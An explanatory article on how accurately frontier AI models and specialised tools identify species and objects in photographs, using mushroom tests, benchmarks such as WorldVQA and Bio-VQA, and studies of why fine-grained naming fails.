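# How reliably frontier AI models identify things in photographs, and how to test them fairly against specialised tools

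## What do a general model and a specialised tool each do with a photograph?

Visual identification means giving the specific name of what a picture shows, such as the species of a mushroom, the disease behind a patch of discoloured skin, or the town in a street scene. "Death cap, *Amanita phalloides*" is an identification, while "a pale mushroom with a greenish cap, under an oak" is only a description, from which a forager could not learn that the mushroom can kill. For years people got such names from specialised tools, each built for a single identification task, like a plant app or a program that sorts images of moles. Many people now ask a general model instead, which is a large language model that accepts images and was not built for any one identification task. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and the strongest current general models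 are called frontier models.

Mushrooms are a good test case for comparing general models with specialised tools because experts have checked large collections of photographs, many species look alike, and a wrong name can lead someone to discard an edible mushroom or die from eating a poisonous one. Suppose a walker in a Danish wood photographs a death cap and sends the picture to ChatGPT and to the app of iNaturalist, a network where members of the public post wildlife sightings and help one another name them. Both reply within seconds, and both may well answer "death cap", but they reach that answer in different ways.

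### From pixels to a ranked list

Both systems receive a photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The app's image model first passes this grid through an encoder, a neural network that condenses the picture into a list of numbers (a vector) capturing what is in it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the two usual encoder designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Its early layers respond to edges and simple textures, and its later layers respond to parts of objects. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, turns each patch into a vector and adds a marker of the patch's position. It then updates each patch's vector using information from all the others. In a classifier, both designs end with one vector for the whole picture, here called *z*.

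What remains is a small calculation. Before training, the builders fixed a list of *K* classes, in this case species. For each class *k* the model holds a learned vector of weights *w<sub>k</sub>* and a constant *b<sub>k</sub>*, and it computes a score:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k$$

A function called softmax then turns the *K* scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

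In a toy example with three species, the network gives scores of 4 to the death cap, 3 to the false death cap and 1 to the grisette, an edible relative. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and the app ranks the species by probability. The network is trained by repeatedly showing it photographs with known names and adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the right name.

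The probabilities always sum to one over the list, so a species missing from the list gets none, and a photograph of it, or of an object such as a boot, still produces a confident-looking ranking of listed species. The list can be very long. According to iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!*, the October 2024 version covered 94,758 taxa, meaning species and other named groups. But the probabilities are only a rough guide to whether a photograph falls outside the list. Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024) tested this in *FungiTastic*, a collection of some 350,000 expert-checked fungus records from Denmark, by using the highest softmax probability to flag species that their classifier had not been trained on. A photograph of a known species got a higher top probability than one of an unknown species about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

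### From pixels to a sentence

The chatbot's model starts in much the same way. According to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models more efficient, most current ones chain together a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The projector converts the encoder's vectors into the form the language model uses to represent text. The picture then becomes a series of extra tokens in the prompt. Tokens are the units a language model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one.

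The number of tokens a photograph becomes depends on the model and on a setting that most users never change. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-6 Astra covers an image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 1,024 patches (billed as 1,229 tokens). By the same rule, a 12-megapixel phone photograph of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels needs 126 × 95 = 11,970 patches at the default setting. The "high" setting shrinks the photograph until 2,500 patches cover it. Smaller models compress images more. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 resizes every image to 896 by 896 pixels, divides it into 4,096 patches and then averages neighbouring patches until 256 tokens remain. Each token covers a square 56 pixels wide, which is a large area when the feature that matters is a thin ring on a stem.

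The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. With *v* for the picture's tokens and *q* for the user's question, the probability of an answer made of tokens *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>n</sub>* is

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, v, q)$$

A general model calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the picture, the question and the text it has written so far. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It also uses a softmax, but over pieces of words, and no step computes a score for each species. Suppose the model gives "Amanita" a probability of 0.8 as the first word and then "phalloides" 0.6 as the second, so the full name has a probability of 0.48. The model might also have written "death cap" or the Polish *muchomor sromotnikowy*. The total probability it gives the species is spread over all these names, and nobody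 adds them up. If a user asks how sure the model is, it writes a percentage in the same way that it wrote the name.

A general model can spell out an unlimited number of names from a finite set of tokens, including species that are on no classifier's list. It can also stop at the genus, invent a species, or decline to answer. Its output looks quite unlike a classifier's. The software company Quesma, which ran a mushroom test, sent ChatGPT a photograph of a bright orange-yellow fungus. ChatGPT gave reasons for its answer (the colour, the antler-like branching, the slightly gelatinous surface, the rotting wood underneath) and added that the fungus was neither poisonous nor edible. To get answers a computer could mark, Quesma asked each model for exactly five Latin names, most likely first. The resulting ranking is simply the order in which the model wrote the names.

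### Models, apps and chat products

The classifier and the language model are both *models*, meaning trained weights that turn an input into an output. The walker used them through an app and a chat product, each of which adds things to the model inside it.

An identification app can use location as well as the image. iNaturalist weights its image model's suggestions with a second model, the Geomodel, which takes a location and returns the species likely to occur there. Suppose the image model gives 0.50 to the eastern destroying angel, a North American species, and 0.40 to the death cap. If the Geomodel rates the American species a hundredth as likely as the death cap in a Danish wood, the death cap moves to the top. In iNaturalist's own evaluation of September 2023, this weighting raised the share of correct first suggestions from 75% to 87%. By default, the app also hides species that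 it does not predict nearby. That usually helps, but in about 6% of observations the correct species was among those hidden.

Date and surroundings can also help. One of the classifiers that Picek and colleagues trained gained 3.6 percentage points when it was also given the habitat, the month and the material the mushroom was growing on. More photographs also add information. A guide on iNaturalist that Quesma quotes calls for at least three per specimen, showing the mushroom where it grows, the cap, and the stem with the gills. General models can take several pictures as well, if the user sends them. But OpenAI's models do not process an image's metadata or file name, so they do not get the time and coordinates that a phone may store with a photograph. If the place matters, somebody has to type it in, or the product has to supply it.

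Chat products mostly add tools to the model. ChatGPT can search the web, according to OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced two models, since retired, that cropped, zoomed and rotated a user's photograph while working on the answer and could combine this with a search. Google's Gemini 3 Flash does something similar by writing a short program that crops the picture, then looking at the crop as a new image. According to Doshi's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), this needs code execution, which developers have to switch on. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same photograph depending on whether code execution is on. Google's search product AI Mode adds still more to the model. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, it can break a photograph into its parts and run several visual searches at once. A name found this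 way may owe more to a matching picture on the web than to anything the model learned in training.

One brand can also cover more than one model. According to iNaturalist (2026), the model that runs on the phone in its new app is slightly simplified compared with the one on its website. When iNaturalist added its Geomodel to Seek, its sister app, it explained that Seek applies the Geomodel only if the user allows access to the phone's location. A claim that "iNaturalist" misidentified something could therefore refer to any of these, and a claim about "ChatGPT" is at least as vague.

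### What an accuracy figure counts

A tester needs photographs with known answers to score any of these systems. The answers that a test treats as correct, called its ground truth, are labels that somebody assigned. Fungi experts assigned the labels in *FungiTastic*, and those for one test set of 2,041 observations are based on DNA.

The tester also has to decide how the system may answer. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compare the common formats on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In an open answer, the system may write any name, and the tester must work out whether "a deadly Amanita" counts as *Amanita phalloides*. Kisel and colleagues convert the answer and all the category names into vectors and take the nearest category. In multiple choice, the system picks from a few names, four in this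 study, of which one is right. The tester can draw the wrong names, called distractors, at random or choose ones that are easy to confuse with the right one. In a closed list, the answer must come from a fixed set of names. A specialised classifier can only answer from its fixed set, but a general model gets the list as part of its instructions, and Kisel and colleagues found that models sometimes answered with a name that was not on it.

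Zero-shot means that the tester uses the system as it comes, with no training examples from the task. Quesma used the general models zero-shot, while the classifiers in *FungiTastic* had first been trained on Danish records up to the end of 2021.

The most common score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the first guess is right. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right name is among the first five guesses. Here are five photographs and five guesses for each. The rankings are invented, but the wrong names are mix-ups that Quesma recorded.

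| Ground truth | First guess | Guesses two to five | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | Death cap | False death cap, grisette, destroying angel, ochre brittlegill | Right | Right |
| Funeral bell | Sheathed woodtuft | Funeral bell, velvet shank, sulphur tuft, common rustgill | Wrong | Right |
| Parasol mushroom | Parasol mushroom | Shaggy parasol, green-spored parasol, giant puffball, freckled dapperling | Right | Right |
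| Hornbeam bolete | Brown birch bolete | Penny bun, bitter bolete, hornbeam bolete, poison pie | Wrong | Right |
| Fool's funnel | The miller | Field mushroom, clouded agaric, fragrant funnel, silky pinkgill | Wrong | Wrong |

The first guess is right for two of the five photographs, so top-1 accuracy is 40%. The right name is among the five guesses for four of the photographs, so top-5 accuracy is 80%.

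### How two figures can differ when the systems do not

The figures in the table could also change with the answer format. If the question about the last photograph offered only four choices (fool's funnel, fly agaric, morel and oyster mushroom), the system that missed the name entirely would probably get it right, because the look-alikes that misled it would not be among them.

Changing a label can also change the score. If an expert re-examined the fourth specimen and decided that it was a brown birch bolete after all, top-1 accuracy would rise from 40% to 60%, even though the system's answers were the same. This happens with real tests. When Kisel and colleagues had people relabel part of ImageNet, one general model gained 10.8 points while the best conventional classifier's score did not change.

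Training and access to information can favour either side. A classifier trained on thousands of Danish photographs, labelled with exactly the names that the test uses, has an advantage over a zero-shot general model. But the general model's training data may include the test photographs themselves, a risk that Picek and colleagues raise for models whose training data may cover the whole internet. Accuracy figures for an app that uses location and a bare model that gets only pixels are also not directly comparable. iNaturalist deals with this by publishing two bars for each group of organisms, one for the image alone and one for image and location together.

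The three errors in the table count equally towards top-1 accuracy, but two of them could kill someone who ate the mushroom. The funeral bell and the fool's funnel are deadly, and the system's first guess for each was an edible species. The third error confused two edible boletes. A second system could score the same 40% and make only harmless errors.

A test's score also depends on which photographs it uses and how many. With five photographs, one changed answer moves the score by 20 points. Results can shift on large tests too. In *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, the iNaturalist team reports that its figures sometimes drifted from month to month, and names the way it draws its test photographs as one possible cause. The choice of species matters as much as the number of photographs. Quesma took about 20 photographs of each species it tested, so a rare dapperling counts as much as a chanterelle.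 The main *FungiTastic* test follows what people in Denmark recorded, so common species dominate. A system that is good at common mushrooms and poor at rare ones will look better on the *FungiTastic* test than on Quesma's.

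## How often do frontier models name the right thing?

In September 2026 the best general model ranked the right species first for about two-thirds of mushroom photographs. Scores on other naming tests from 2026 range from under 20% to 100%. Differences between models explain some of that range, but at least as much comes from what the testers photographed and how specific a name they wanted.

### The September 2026 mushroom test

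Piotr Migdał, who ran the test for Quesma, wanted species that a forager could find in a forest. He combined Poland's official list of mushrooms that can be sold with Wikipedia's list of deadly species, and kept those with photographs in *FungiTastic*. That left 55 species, of which Quesma's page marks 36 as edible and 19 as poisonous or deadly. The yellow knight was on both lists, because some countries treat it as edible and others as deadly.

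The photographs are ordinary, like those people take with a phone. Migdał aimed for 20 of each species, taken from the part of *FungiTastic* reserved for testing, which holds records from 2023. He added photographs from 2022 for a few rare species, but some species still fell short, so the total was 1,040 rather than 1,100.

Every model got the same short prompt with each photograph, asking for five Latin names and nothing else. The prompt did not list the 55 species, so a random guess would almost never be right. The models could not ask for a second photograph or add a warning, though Quesma later also asked the question in ordinary chat form. Migdał tried telling the models that the photograph came from Denmark, but this did not help.

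Quesma published these results for nine models:

| Model | Cost of the whole test | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.15 | 65% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $18.94 | 54% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $12.88 | 51% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.24 | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $8.00 | 44% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.27 | 42% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $4.82 | 35% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1.53 | 32% | 47% |
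| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.78 | 30% | 49% |

Google's lead is large, and higher running costs don't explain it. GPT-6 Astra cost more than four times as much to run as Gemini 3.8 Flash and scored 11 points lower. GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, processed all 1,040 photographs for 24 cents, about a fiftieth of what Claude Fable 5.1 cost. It scored four points lower than Fable on the first guess and two points higher when the first five guesses counted. Price predicts accuracy better within a single company's range. Among Anthropic's three models in the table, and among the three versions of GPT-5.6, the more expensive model was always more accurate on the first guess.

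Newer versions were not clearly better. In Quesma's first post, three Gemini Flash releases scored within four points of one another, including Gemini 3.6 Flash at 64% and Gemini 3.7 Flash at 61%. Claude Fable 5 scored 53% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 51%. Differences this small could be chance, but they show no sign of the steady improvement people expect from new releases. The table does not include the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

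The gap between the two accuracy columns is 15 to 25 points, so for roughly one photograph in five, a typical model listed the right name but ranked another above it. Such an answer can still help someone who checks all five candidates against a field guide, but anyone who reads only the first gets the wrong mushroom. Gemini 3.8 Flash left the right species out of its five names for 15% of the photographs, or about 156 of them. Some of those may be impossible for anyone to identify, since Migdał notes that one photograph may not be enough even for an expert. The best possible score on this test is therefore probably below 100%, though nobody has measured how far below.

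### Parasols are easy and dapperlings are not

Accuracy also varied enormously from one species to the next. Quesma's first post gives the share of correct answers for eight of the 55:

| Species | Quesma's label | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Parasol mushroom | Edible | 82% |
| Death cap | Deadly | 46% |
| Funeral bell | Deadly | 39% |
| Fool's funnel | Deadly | 30% |
| False saffron milkcap | Edible | 29% |
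| Splendid webcap | Deadly | 16% |
| Hornbeam bolete | Edible | 9% |
| Fatal dapperling | Deadly | 5% |

Quesma does not say whether these percentages describe one model or several, but they almost certainly pool the answers of several models, presumably all those in the first post. With 20 photographs of a species, a single model can only score in steps of 5%, so it could not score 46% on death caps or 82% on parasols. The models in the first post included weak ones such as DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision, which got only 30% of all the photographs right, so the best model probably recognises death caps more than 46% of the time. Quesma has published every model's answers, so readers can work out the figure for any one model.

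The hard species include edible ones, and the deadly species vary in difficulty. The models almost never identified the hornbeam bolete, which is edible, and 73% of the time they named another edible species, such as the brown birch bolete. Similarly, 48% of the answers for the false saffron milkcap named edible species such as the saffron milk cap, a close relative. Quesma found that most errors were harmless in this way, with one bolete mistaken for another or one milkcap for another. But 17% of the answers for death caps named an edible species.

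Quesma picked these eight species to illustrate mistakes, and their scores average only 32%, so the other 47 are probably easier on the whole. How often a user sees the right name also depends on the mix of species they photograph. At these rates, someone who photographs nine parasols for every death cap would see the right name 78% of the time, but that would fall to 50% if the proportions were reversed.

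### Yogurt, cars and strawberries

The *Visual Identification Benchmark*, a ranking published by the computer-vision software company Roboflow, seems to show the opposite. In its 19 November 2026 update, 13 of 73 models scored 95% or more and the median model scored 86.5%. Three entries scored 100%. GPT-6.2 Sol, a successor to the GPT-5.6 Sol that got 42% of the mushrooms right, scored 97.9%.

Roboflow's three sample questions explain much of this. One is about the brand name on the labels in a picture of yogurt, and the right answer is "Yoplait". Another is about the colour of the vehicle immediately to the left of a bright green car, and the answer is black. The third is about a red fruit that appears both in a metal container and in some small white bowls, and the answer is "strawberry".

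The first question requires a model to read, and the second requires it to find the right car and describe it. Only the third tests visual identification, and most small children know the answer. None of the three requires telling apart things that look alike, which is what makes mushrooms hard to identify. The benchmark has only 32 images, and if the other 29 resemble these three, any competent model should score near 100%.

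Roboflow's scoring is also forgiving. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compares each answer with the ground truth and accepts correct answers that are worded differently or include extra words. Roboflow also publishes a stricter score that counts only exact matches, and GPT-6.2 Sol drops to 88.5% on it. Letting GPT-6.2 Sol think for longer made no real difference. It scored 96.9% at high effort, one point lower than at low effort.

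The two tests don't contradict each other, because a model can be nearly perfect at finding, reading and describing what is in a picture, and at naming familiar things, while getting a third or more of the mushrooms wrong.

### Vehicles, products and brands

The fullest test of naming beyond the natural world is *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026). It asks models to name the thing in each of 3,500 pictures, in nine categories that range from landmarks and logos to vehicles and animals. Its rules would have excluded the yogurt question, because no image may contain text that gives the answer away. The name must also be specific, so a model shown a Bichon Frise has to give the breed, and "dog" counts as wrong.

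To exclude pictures the models might have seen in training, the researchers compared each candidate with LAION and Common Crawl, two huge public collections of web data, and discarded near-duplicates. Where that left gaps, they took stills from videos. A language model marked the answers. People checked a sample of 160 and disagreed with the model's marking on three.

These were the scores in January 2026 for the leading model from each of the three big American companies:

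| Category | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles and transport | 45.1 | 43.5 | 30.7 |
| Objects and products | 48.1 | 39.6 | 26.6 |
| Brands and logos | 52.4 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| Sports | 59.4 | 54.9 | 40.8 |
| Nature | 45.1 | 32.5 | 24.3 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 47.4 | 36.8 | 28.0 |

The category rows use the F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model answered correctly with the share it answered correctly among those it attempted. These three models declined very few questions, so their F-scores are close to plain accuracy. No model that Zhou and colleagues tested reached 50% overall. All three models did best on brands and sports. Claude Opus 4.5 was within two points of Gemini 3 Pro on vehicles but almost 13 points behind on nature.

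Gemini 3 Pro's score of about half probably understates how often it can name the things people photograph, because Zhou and colleagues made the test hard on purpose. They tried every candidate question on five frontier models, dropped each question that all five got right, and then removed some of the remaining easy ones at random. This can lower a score a great deal. Suppose a model can name 70 out of 100 candidate pictures, and all five screening models also got 40 of those 70 right. Dropping those 40 leaves the model with 30 right answers out of 60, so its score falls from 70% to 50% although it knows as much as before. For 28% of the questions that remained, none of the five models had been right, so a model that knew only what those five knew could hardly score above 72%.

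Later models have done better. Kimi (2026), the July announcement of the Chinese model Kimi K3, reports 56.7% for Claude Fable 5, 51.0% for Kimi K3 and 41.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from a variant called ForceAnswer, which, judging by its name, does not let a model decline to answer. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, also employs Zhou and colleagues, so it is testing its own model on its own benchmark. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1*, from mid-2026, reports 53.0% for Seed2.1 Pro, 44.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 34.6% for GPT-5.5. Moonshot's table gives GPT-5.5 38.5%, about four points more, so anyone comparing scores across the two tables should allow for at least that much difference between the companies' runs.

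Small models are far behind. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 in November. On WorldVQA's English questions, the smaller scored 17.5% and the larger 20.5%. The larger one scored more than twice as high on two other collections of naming questions, with 44.6% on SimpleVQA and 41.6% on ViQuAE. Changing the questions therefore affected the score much more than moving to the larger model did.

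### Diagnosing from scans

*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) compares models with people on 50 expert-level "spot diagnosis" cases, in which the reader has to name the condition from the images. The cases span several kinds of scan. In September 2025 the researchers gave them to five models through the models' own websites, as a doctor or a patient might, and let the models use their reasoning modes. They ran the test three times, and experts scored the answers without knowing whose they were.

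Board-certified radiologists got 83% of the cases right, and radiologists still in training got 45%. The best model, GPT-5, got 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 29%. The cases were hard enough that trainees missed more than half of them, so these scores are weak evidence of how well models read routine scans. They are also weak evidence about current models, because they date from autumn 2025 and OpenAI and Google have released many models since.

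*VIALS-AA* (2026), published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis on 6 November, is a newer test that includes Gemini 4. It measures how well models examine scientific images and reason about the evidence in them, but not whether they can name what an image shows, such as a rare tumour. Models were given 161 tasks and could run code and use tools to inspect the images. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, answering 103 tasks (64%) correctly in all three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra answered 101.

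### Is vision one ability?

If vision were a single ability, the models best at one image task would tend to be best at the others, and one score would be enough to choose between them. Two models in Quesma's test also appear in Moonshot's table, so we can check this directly. The table includes PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic visual perception, and MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level academic questions with images.

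| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Quesma's mushrooms, top-1 | 53% | 42% |
| WorldVQA ForceAnswer | 56.7% | 41.8% |
| PerceptionBench | 57.2% | 59.7% |
| MMMU-Pro | 81.2% | 83.0% |

Claude Fable 5 leads by 11 and 15 points on the two tests that require names, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads slightly on the other two. Kimi K3 is between them on all three of Moonshot's tests, so the order of the three models on WorldVQA is reversed on the other two. The gap between models varies even more in ByteDance Seed's table, where Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are about one point apart on WorldVQA, but Opus gets 22.2% and GPT-5.5 gets 55.9% on BabyVision, another perception test.

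One explanation is that these tests draw on at least two abilities. The first is seeing what is in the picture and reasoning about it, and the second is knowing what many particular things look like and what people call them. The best models now perform similarly on academic questions about images but differ much more in how well they name things.

The evidence for this is thin in places, because it rests on a handful of models and the companies that make some of them ran several of the tests. Some general strength also clearly helps with everything. A version of DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision that scored 30% on the mushrooms also scored only 68.8% on Roboflow's easy questions, near the bottom of that ranking. Quesma's table also showed that, within one company's range, the more expensive model was reliably better at mushrooms. But general strength does not explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash, at under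 a quarter of the price, beat GPT-6 Astra by 11 points on mushrooms, when Astra came within two tasks of Google's much newer Gemini 4 Carbon on scientific images.

Naming also seems to involve more than one ability. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly matched Gemini 3 Pro on vehicles but fell far behind on nature, and the models in Quesma's pool recognised parasol mushrooms 16 times as often as fatal dapperlings.

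The benchmarks that companies usually quote are poorly suited to showing how well a model identifies things in photographs. According to *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026), they mostly measure reasoning and language understanding about images and overlook object recognition and the fine distinctions between similar things. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on MMMU-Pro, but it gave about 11 fewer correct names per hundred on Quesma's photographs.

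## Why do general models miss fine distinctions?

General models make more mistakes as the name they have to give becomes more specific. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* with a benchmark called Bio-VQA. They asked 18 general models to name the organisms in 100,000 photographs at every level of biological classification, from phylum (all vertebrates belong to one) down to the two-word scientific name, without a list to choose from. The table compares the models' average accuracy with that of BioCLIP-2, a specialised tool that names organisms.

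| Level | Average of 18 general models | BioCLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5% | 92.5% |
| Class | 54.5% | 87.4% |
| Order | 54.1% | 82.1% |
| Family | 38.2% | 77.5% |
| Genus | 24.7% | 69.1% |
| Scientific name | 12.3% | 54.4% |

The average score falls at every step, though barely between class and order, and ends at a sixth of where it began. Even the phylum score overstates the models' ability. Half the photographs show chordates, the phylum that includes vertebrates, so a program that ignored the picture and always answered "Chordata" would score 50%. Three of the 18 models scored lower. The best general model scored 73.1% on class, fairly close to the specialist BioCLIP-2, but only 26.9% on scientific names, about half the specialist's score. Rayeed and colleagues treat BioCLIP-2's score as an optimistic upper bound because it learned from the collection that supplied the test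 photographs and picks from a closed list.

Anyone can download the 18 general models in Bio-VQA, and none has more than 38 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether frontier proprietary models behave the same way. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) partly fills that gap, reporting that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also lose accuracy as the names get more specific. It gives exact figures for InternVL3, an open model that chose from listed options. InternVL3 identified a bird's class 99.8% of the time, its genus 90.8% of the time, and its species 61.2% of the time when the options were all from the same genus.

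A model can give a wrong name for several reasons. One of Quesma's test photographs shows a death cap from above, with a slug-nibbled, olive-brown cap and the stem hidden. Only one of nine chat models named the death cap as a leading candidate, and most of the others suggested a brittlegill, from a genus with many edible species. Perhaps their encoders lost some detail that separates the two. Perhaps the models never learned what a death cap looks like from above, or they learned it but failed to connect this picture with the name. Or the photograph may not contain enough information, because it doesn't show the sac at the base of the stem, which would settle the identification. The wrong answer looks the same in all four cases, so telling them apart takes an experiment.

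### Does the encoder lose the detail?

Researchers can test an encoder without the language model by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the vectors the encoder produces from labelled photographs. If the probe can tell the species apart, the encoder kept the detail needed to distinguish them, even if the full model answers incorrectly.

Yu and colleagues compared probes with the models' own answers. These are their results for Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba:

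| What the pictures show | Linear probe | Model's multiple-choice answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, ordinary photographs | 55.7% | 92.3% |
| Dog breeds | 77.3% | 96.3% |
| Skin disease | 72.5% | 66.5% |
| Aircraft, seen from above | 96.0% | 71.3% |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the probe scored 25 points higher than the model even though it had to choose among all 27 aircraft types and the model only among the options in the question. The encoder had therefore kept the detail, and the model failed at some later stage. Yu and colleagues blame the scarcity of such specialised material in the models' training data.

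They read the first two rows the other way, as a sign of weak visual features, which is less convincing. Choosing among 100 aircraft types is harder than choosing among a few, and a model that picks correctly 92% of the time must see enough to reject the other options. A probe's score is also only a minimum estimate of the information in the features, because a more complex classifier might extract more.

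Some detail does disappear before it reaches the language model. In LLaVA, an older open model, Yu and colleagues ran the probe on the vectors before and after the projector, which passes them to the language model. Accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 79.8% to 73.2%, and the average loss over five datasets was 3.4 percentage points. They suspect the cause is the projector's training captions, many of which describe a particular species in general terms. Retraining the projector on captions with exact names raised accuracy on the birds to 75.1%, recovering less than a third of the loss.

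Making encoders bigger hardly improved their accuracy. Enlarging DINOv2, an encoder trained only on images, raised its average accuracy by 0.6 points the first time and 0.3 the second. The training method made much more difference. On birds, a small DINOv2, which had learned to tell images apart, scored 8 points higher than a larger encoder that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images.

Outsiders can't run a probe on GPT or Gemini because a probe needs the encoder's vectors. Yu and colleagues instead asked Gemini 3.5 Flash about individual features of a bird. It was right 86% of the time on bill length, 61% on colours and 47% on shapes, but only 23% on tail shape. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had scored 47% on colours and 49% on shapes, so the newer model was clearly better at colour but no better at shape. Mushroom identification depends heavily on shape, including whether there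 is a ring, how the gills meet the stem and whether the base is swollen.

However, a model that sees details well may still be poor at naming what it sees. In Bio-VQA, the small model Molmo 2 ranked first at identifying which part of a bird a marker pointed to, but fifteenth of 18 at naming the bird. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked second at naming and twelfth in the tests of locating body parts.

Bio-VQA also tested whether models attend to fine markings, by showing two photographs and asking whether they show the same individual animal. In the hard version, photographs of different animals shared a pose, background and lighting, while photographs of the same animal looked as different as possible. Seventeen of the 18 general models did worse than chance because they went by the overall look. MegaDescriptor, the benchmark's second specialist, also did worse than chance, although it is built to match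 photographs of individual animals. Specialised tools can therefore share general models' weakness on hard pairs.

### Species that the model never learned

If missing knowledge is the problem, models should score well on well-documented species and badly on obscure ones. Yu and colleagues looked for this pattern by asking two yes-or-no questions about each photograph, one with the right name and one with the name of a related category. Guessing would score 50%. LLaVA scored nearly 90% on some birds and about 30% on others. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had similarly uneven scores on aircraft, flowers and dogs.

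Yu and colleagues tested whether the bird species LLaVA scored poorly on were simply harder to tell apart. After they trained it further on an equal number of photographs of every species, it did well on all of them, so the differences were visible and the model had lacked training on them. The researchers found almost none of the species, easy or hard, in LLaVA's original image training data. By elimination, they concluded that the unevenness came mostly from the language model inside LLaVA, which had learned about some birds and not others from text. Counting how often each bird appears in the language model's own training text would test this directly.

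Models' wrong answers also suggest why they fail. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, tested four small general models, of 2 to 8 billion parameters, on 96 animal species in September. The models named the mule deer correctly only 3.1% of the time, mostly because they confused it with its closest relative. They got the aardvark right 17.1% of the time, and their wrong answers were scattered across unrelated animals. Nothing else looks much like an aardvark, so most likely the models had barely learned it.

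Quesma's mushrooms divide in much the same way. The models usually took the hornbeam bolete for another bolete, so they seem to have recognised the group but missed the distinction. The errors on the fatal dapperling look more like a lack of knowledge, because they included not only other dapperlings but also the fairy ring champignon, the earthy powdercap and the spotted toughshank, none of which is a close relative.

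A general model that doesn't know a species' scientific name can invent one. When Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues asked models for scientific names without giving them a list to choose from, between 5.9% and 9.6% of the answers across two sets of photographs had the right form but named no existing species. On the set with more species, 6.3% of the answers combined a real genus with an invented second word, and 3.3% had an invented genus as well. Google's Gemma 3 invented names three to eight times as often as any of the Qwen3-VL models, and the larger Qwen models did so less often than the smaller ones. These are small, compressed models, so the rates are weak evidence about frontier models.

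A tester can check whether a model lacks the relevant knowledge by asking it, without a picture, how a fatal dapperling differs from a stinking dapperling. If it cannot answer, a sharper photograph is unlikely to help. Another test is to add labelled reference photographs to the prompt and see whether accuracy jumps. *DeepTaxon* (2026) describes a system that always does this. Its premise is that general models cannot memorise the fine visual features of tens of thousands of species, or reliably produce their Latin names from memory.

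### Knowing the species but not finding the name

In Bio-VQA, 18 models averaged 3.9% when asked for a species' common name and 64.5% when choosing from four names for the same photographs. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models recognise names they cannot recall. That is probably true of some species, but the gap overstates how often this happens, because a list of four names usually leaves out the closest look-alikes. The 3.9% may also be too low, since many species have several common names and a right answer under another name may not have counted. The same models wrote the correct scientific name three times as often.

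Better evidence comes from *Fine-R1* (He, Geng and Peng, 2026), which investigates what improves inside a model when it gets better at naming. The study trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on birds, dogs, pets, flowers, cars and aircraft, with only four photographs per category. The model first studied 404 worked examples, each of which described a picture, listed candidate names, compared them and chose one. It then practised by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. At this stage, each photograph came with another of the same category and one of its closest lookalike, and the model was trained to respond differently to the lookalike.

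When the model chose from listed names, its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 85.2%. Even on the 40% of categories that He and colleagues had kept out of the training, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 81.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which just shows the model pictures and their names, raised accuracy by 4 points on the categories in the training but lowered it by 6 points on the rest.

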